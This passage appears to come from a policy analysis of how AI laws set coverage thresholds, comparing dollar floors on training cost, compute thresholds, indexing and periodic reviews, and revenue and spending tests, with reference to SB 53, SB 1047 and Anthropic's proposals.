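**Periodic review.** If the regulator reviews the figures in years 0 and 2, it misses the fall in compute prices that a review in year 1 would have caught. The model trained in year 1 was exempt when training started, and it stays exempt after the year 2 review.

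The time between reviews matters a lot when prices fall steadily. At 45 percent annual growth, the compute equivalent of the floor rises by 110 percent between reviews if they happen every two years, and by 45 percent if they happen every year. Heim and Koessler wanted the American government to check its compute threshold at least every couple of months, which would keep the rise between checks to about 6 percent. Anthropic's June framework recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year. A reviewer who could only raise thresholds, as under the federal FRONTIER Act, could not have cut the floor to $80 million in the example.

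A reviewer also has to know the floor's purpose. The right response to the fall in year 1 is to leave the floor alone if Congress wants to spare startups, but to lower it if Congress wants to cover every model above 10^26 operations. In its comments on California's 2025 frontier AI report, LawAI, a legal research group, recommended purpose clauses along with periodic reviews. It also recommended naming a capable body to make the updates and giving it enough information and expertise.

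Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises Anthropic's draft for allowing too little of this flexibility. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, who wants a federal system that "can evolve in time" if it is going to replace state laws.

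### Why a full correction makes the floor redundant

Several rows of the table are identical to the row with no floor, and the algebra shows why. At a price p per operation, a run of N operations passes the floor F if:

p × N > F

A correction that fully offsets price changes has to move F in proportion to p. If prices halve, the floor must halve, and if prices rise by 56 percent, so must the floor. So F always equals p multiplied by some constant number of operations, C*. The test becomes:

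p × N > p × C*

The price cancels, leaving N > C*. The floor is now a second compute threshold, and it never moves.

In the example, C* is 10^26, so the dollar floor covers the same runs as the compute threshold. If the legislature had set the index in year 1, when 10^26 operations cost $80 million, and kept $100 million as the floor's starting value, C* would be 1.25 × 10^26. The law would cover only runs above that number, and the 10^26 threshold would have no effect. If the law joined the two tests with "or", the lower figure would set the threshold. In each case, the legislature could have written a single number of operations and no dollar figure.

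Fixed reference prices also turn a dollar threshold into a compute threshold, because the price of compute, p, becomes a constant. A regulator who perfectly maintained the original scope would enforce a compute threshold too, but with more administrative work than if the law set one directly.

The floor therefore has a separate effect only because it drifts. It protects startups only by letting the effective threshold rise, so a legislature can't keep that protection and also stop the rise. Under any full correction, the developer of the $16 million run in the earlier example would have duties.

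This assumes that all developers pay the same price per operation. They don't, so even a perfectly indexed floor could treat two runs of the same size differently. A 16-bit run can cost twice as much as an 8-bit one, and a run with poor utilisation costs more than an efficient one. However much prices moved, an indexed floor might keep covering the more expensive run and exempting the cheaper one. It's hard to think of a safety reason for this, and it would reward efficient developers with an exemption for models that may be just as capable.

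With a partial correction, the floor would still affect which runs the law covers. If the floor fell by half as much as compute prices in logarithmic terms, C would grow by about 20 percent a year instead of 45 percent. But a statute could raise the compute threshold by 20 percent a year directly, and developers would know the figure years ahead. The two rules differ only when prices depart from their trend. In a year like 2026, the scheduled threshold would keep rising, while the floor would bring runs back under the law because fewer companies could afford them. That is the best argument for using dollars if the aim is to follow what developers can afford.

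Heim and Koessler's idea of tying the threshold to the largest model so far would raise it much faster than falling chip prices would. If that model used 5 × 10^26 operations and frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would reach 1.25 × 10^27 operations after two years. A fixed dollar threshold that initially applied at 10^26 operations would reach about 2.1 × 10^26 in the same time. A legislator who agrees with Sacks that only true frontier companies should have duties might prefer the threshold tied to the largest model, since it doesn't depend on chip prices.

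### Revenue and spending tests

A revenue test measures the company instead of the training run, so compute prices don't directly change which companies it covers. Suppose the first developer in the example has revenue of $450 million in year 0, and that revenue grows by 10 percent a year. With a $500 million revenue threshold, the developer is exempt in year 0 and in year 1, when its revenue is $495 million. The law covers it in year 2, when its revenue reaches about $545 million.

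Inflation gradually widens the coverage of an unindexed revenue threshold, while cheaper computing narrows the coverage of a dollar floor on computing costs. A company with $450 million in revenue that only raised its prices by 3 percent a year, in line with inflation, would pass $500 million in about three and a half years without selling anything more. If its revenue grew 10 percent a year, indexing the threshold to 3 percent inflation would delay coverage by only about six months, because most of the growth is real. Anthropic's framework applies an inflation adjustment to its $500 million revenue figure but not to its $1 billion spending figure.

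Negotiations have changed these thresholds more than decades of inflation would. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed, an increase that 3 percent annual inflation would take about 54 years to produce. Anthropic's example revenue cutoffs moved by the same amount. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) mentioned annual revenue of around $100 million as a possible cutoff, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending.

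A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that could train an enormous model without selling anything. The spending alternative addresses this, but it makes coverage depend on compute prices again. Suppose a company spends $750 million a year on research, including $500 million on rented chips. If rents rise by 57 percent, the same research costs $1.035 billion, and the company passes the $1 billion threshold without running any more experiments. If rents fall, it can do more research before it reaches the threshold.

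### Whether rental indexes are steady enough for a law

The new rental indexes are useful evidence for a regulator, but they are probably not steady enough yet to decide alone whether a law applies. Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026. A $100 million floor tied to it would have risen to $214 million. California's consumer price index, which SB 1047 used, has recently risen about 3 percent a year.

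Choosing a steadier index doesn't solve the problem. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's figure for one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent, while its composite index fell slightly. The composite was steadier partly because it missed much of the change in the market. A $100 million floor would have risen to $138 million if linked to the contract figure, and fallen to about $99 million if linked to the composite.

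The effect of jumps in the index depends on where the law uses it. If the law uses one index both to price the run and to adjust the floor on the same day, the index cancels out, as p did in the algebra, and the result is a fixed compute threshold. If the law prices the run with one index and adjusts the floor with another, any difference between their movements shifts the threshold. If the floor is fixed and the developer uses an index to price the run, as might have happened under SB 1047 or New York's 2025 act, the full movement of the index affects the threshold.

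A legislature that still wanted a floor could reduce the uncertainty by naming one index, one chip and one kind of contract, and by averaging prices over the previous calendar year. Developers would know the price before they planned a run, though it could be badly out of date by the time they started. The law would also need a fallback in case the private company that publishes the index changed its method or stopped publishing.

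The indexes also track the price of a chip-hour, but the amount of compute that the $100 million floor represents depends on the price per operation. If renters moved from H100s to chips that were 2.3 times as fast and rented for the same hourly price, an hourly index would show no change, but $100 million would buy 2.3 times as many operations. Someone would have to convert chip-hours into operations, using an agreed number format and utilisation rate, and revise the conversion for each new generation of chips.

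Most of these series are too short for the kind of indexing clause that SB 1047 used. The first full calendar-year average from Platts, for example, will cover 2027. A clause based on the change between two yearly averages could not use Platts prices to adjust a floor until January 2029.
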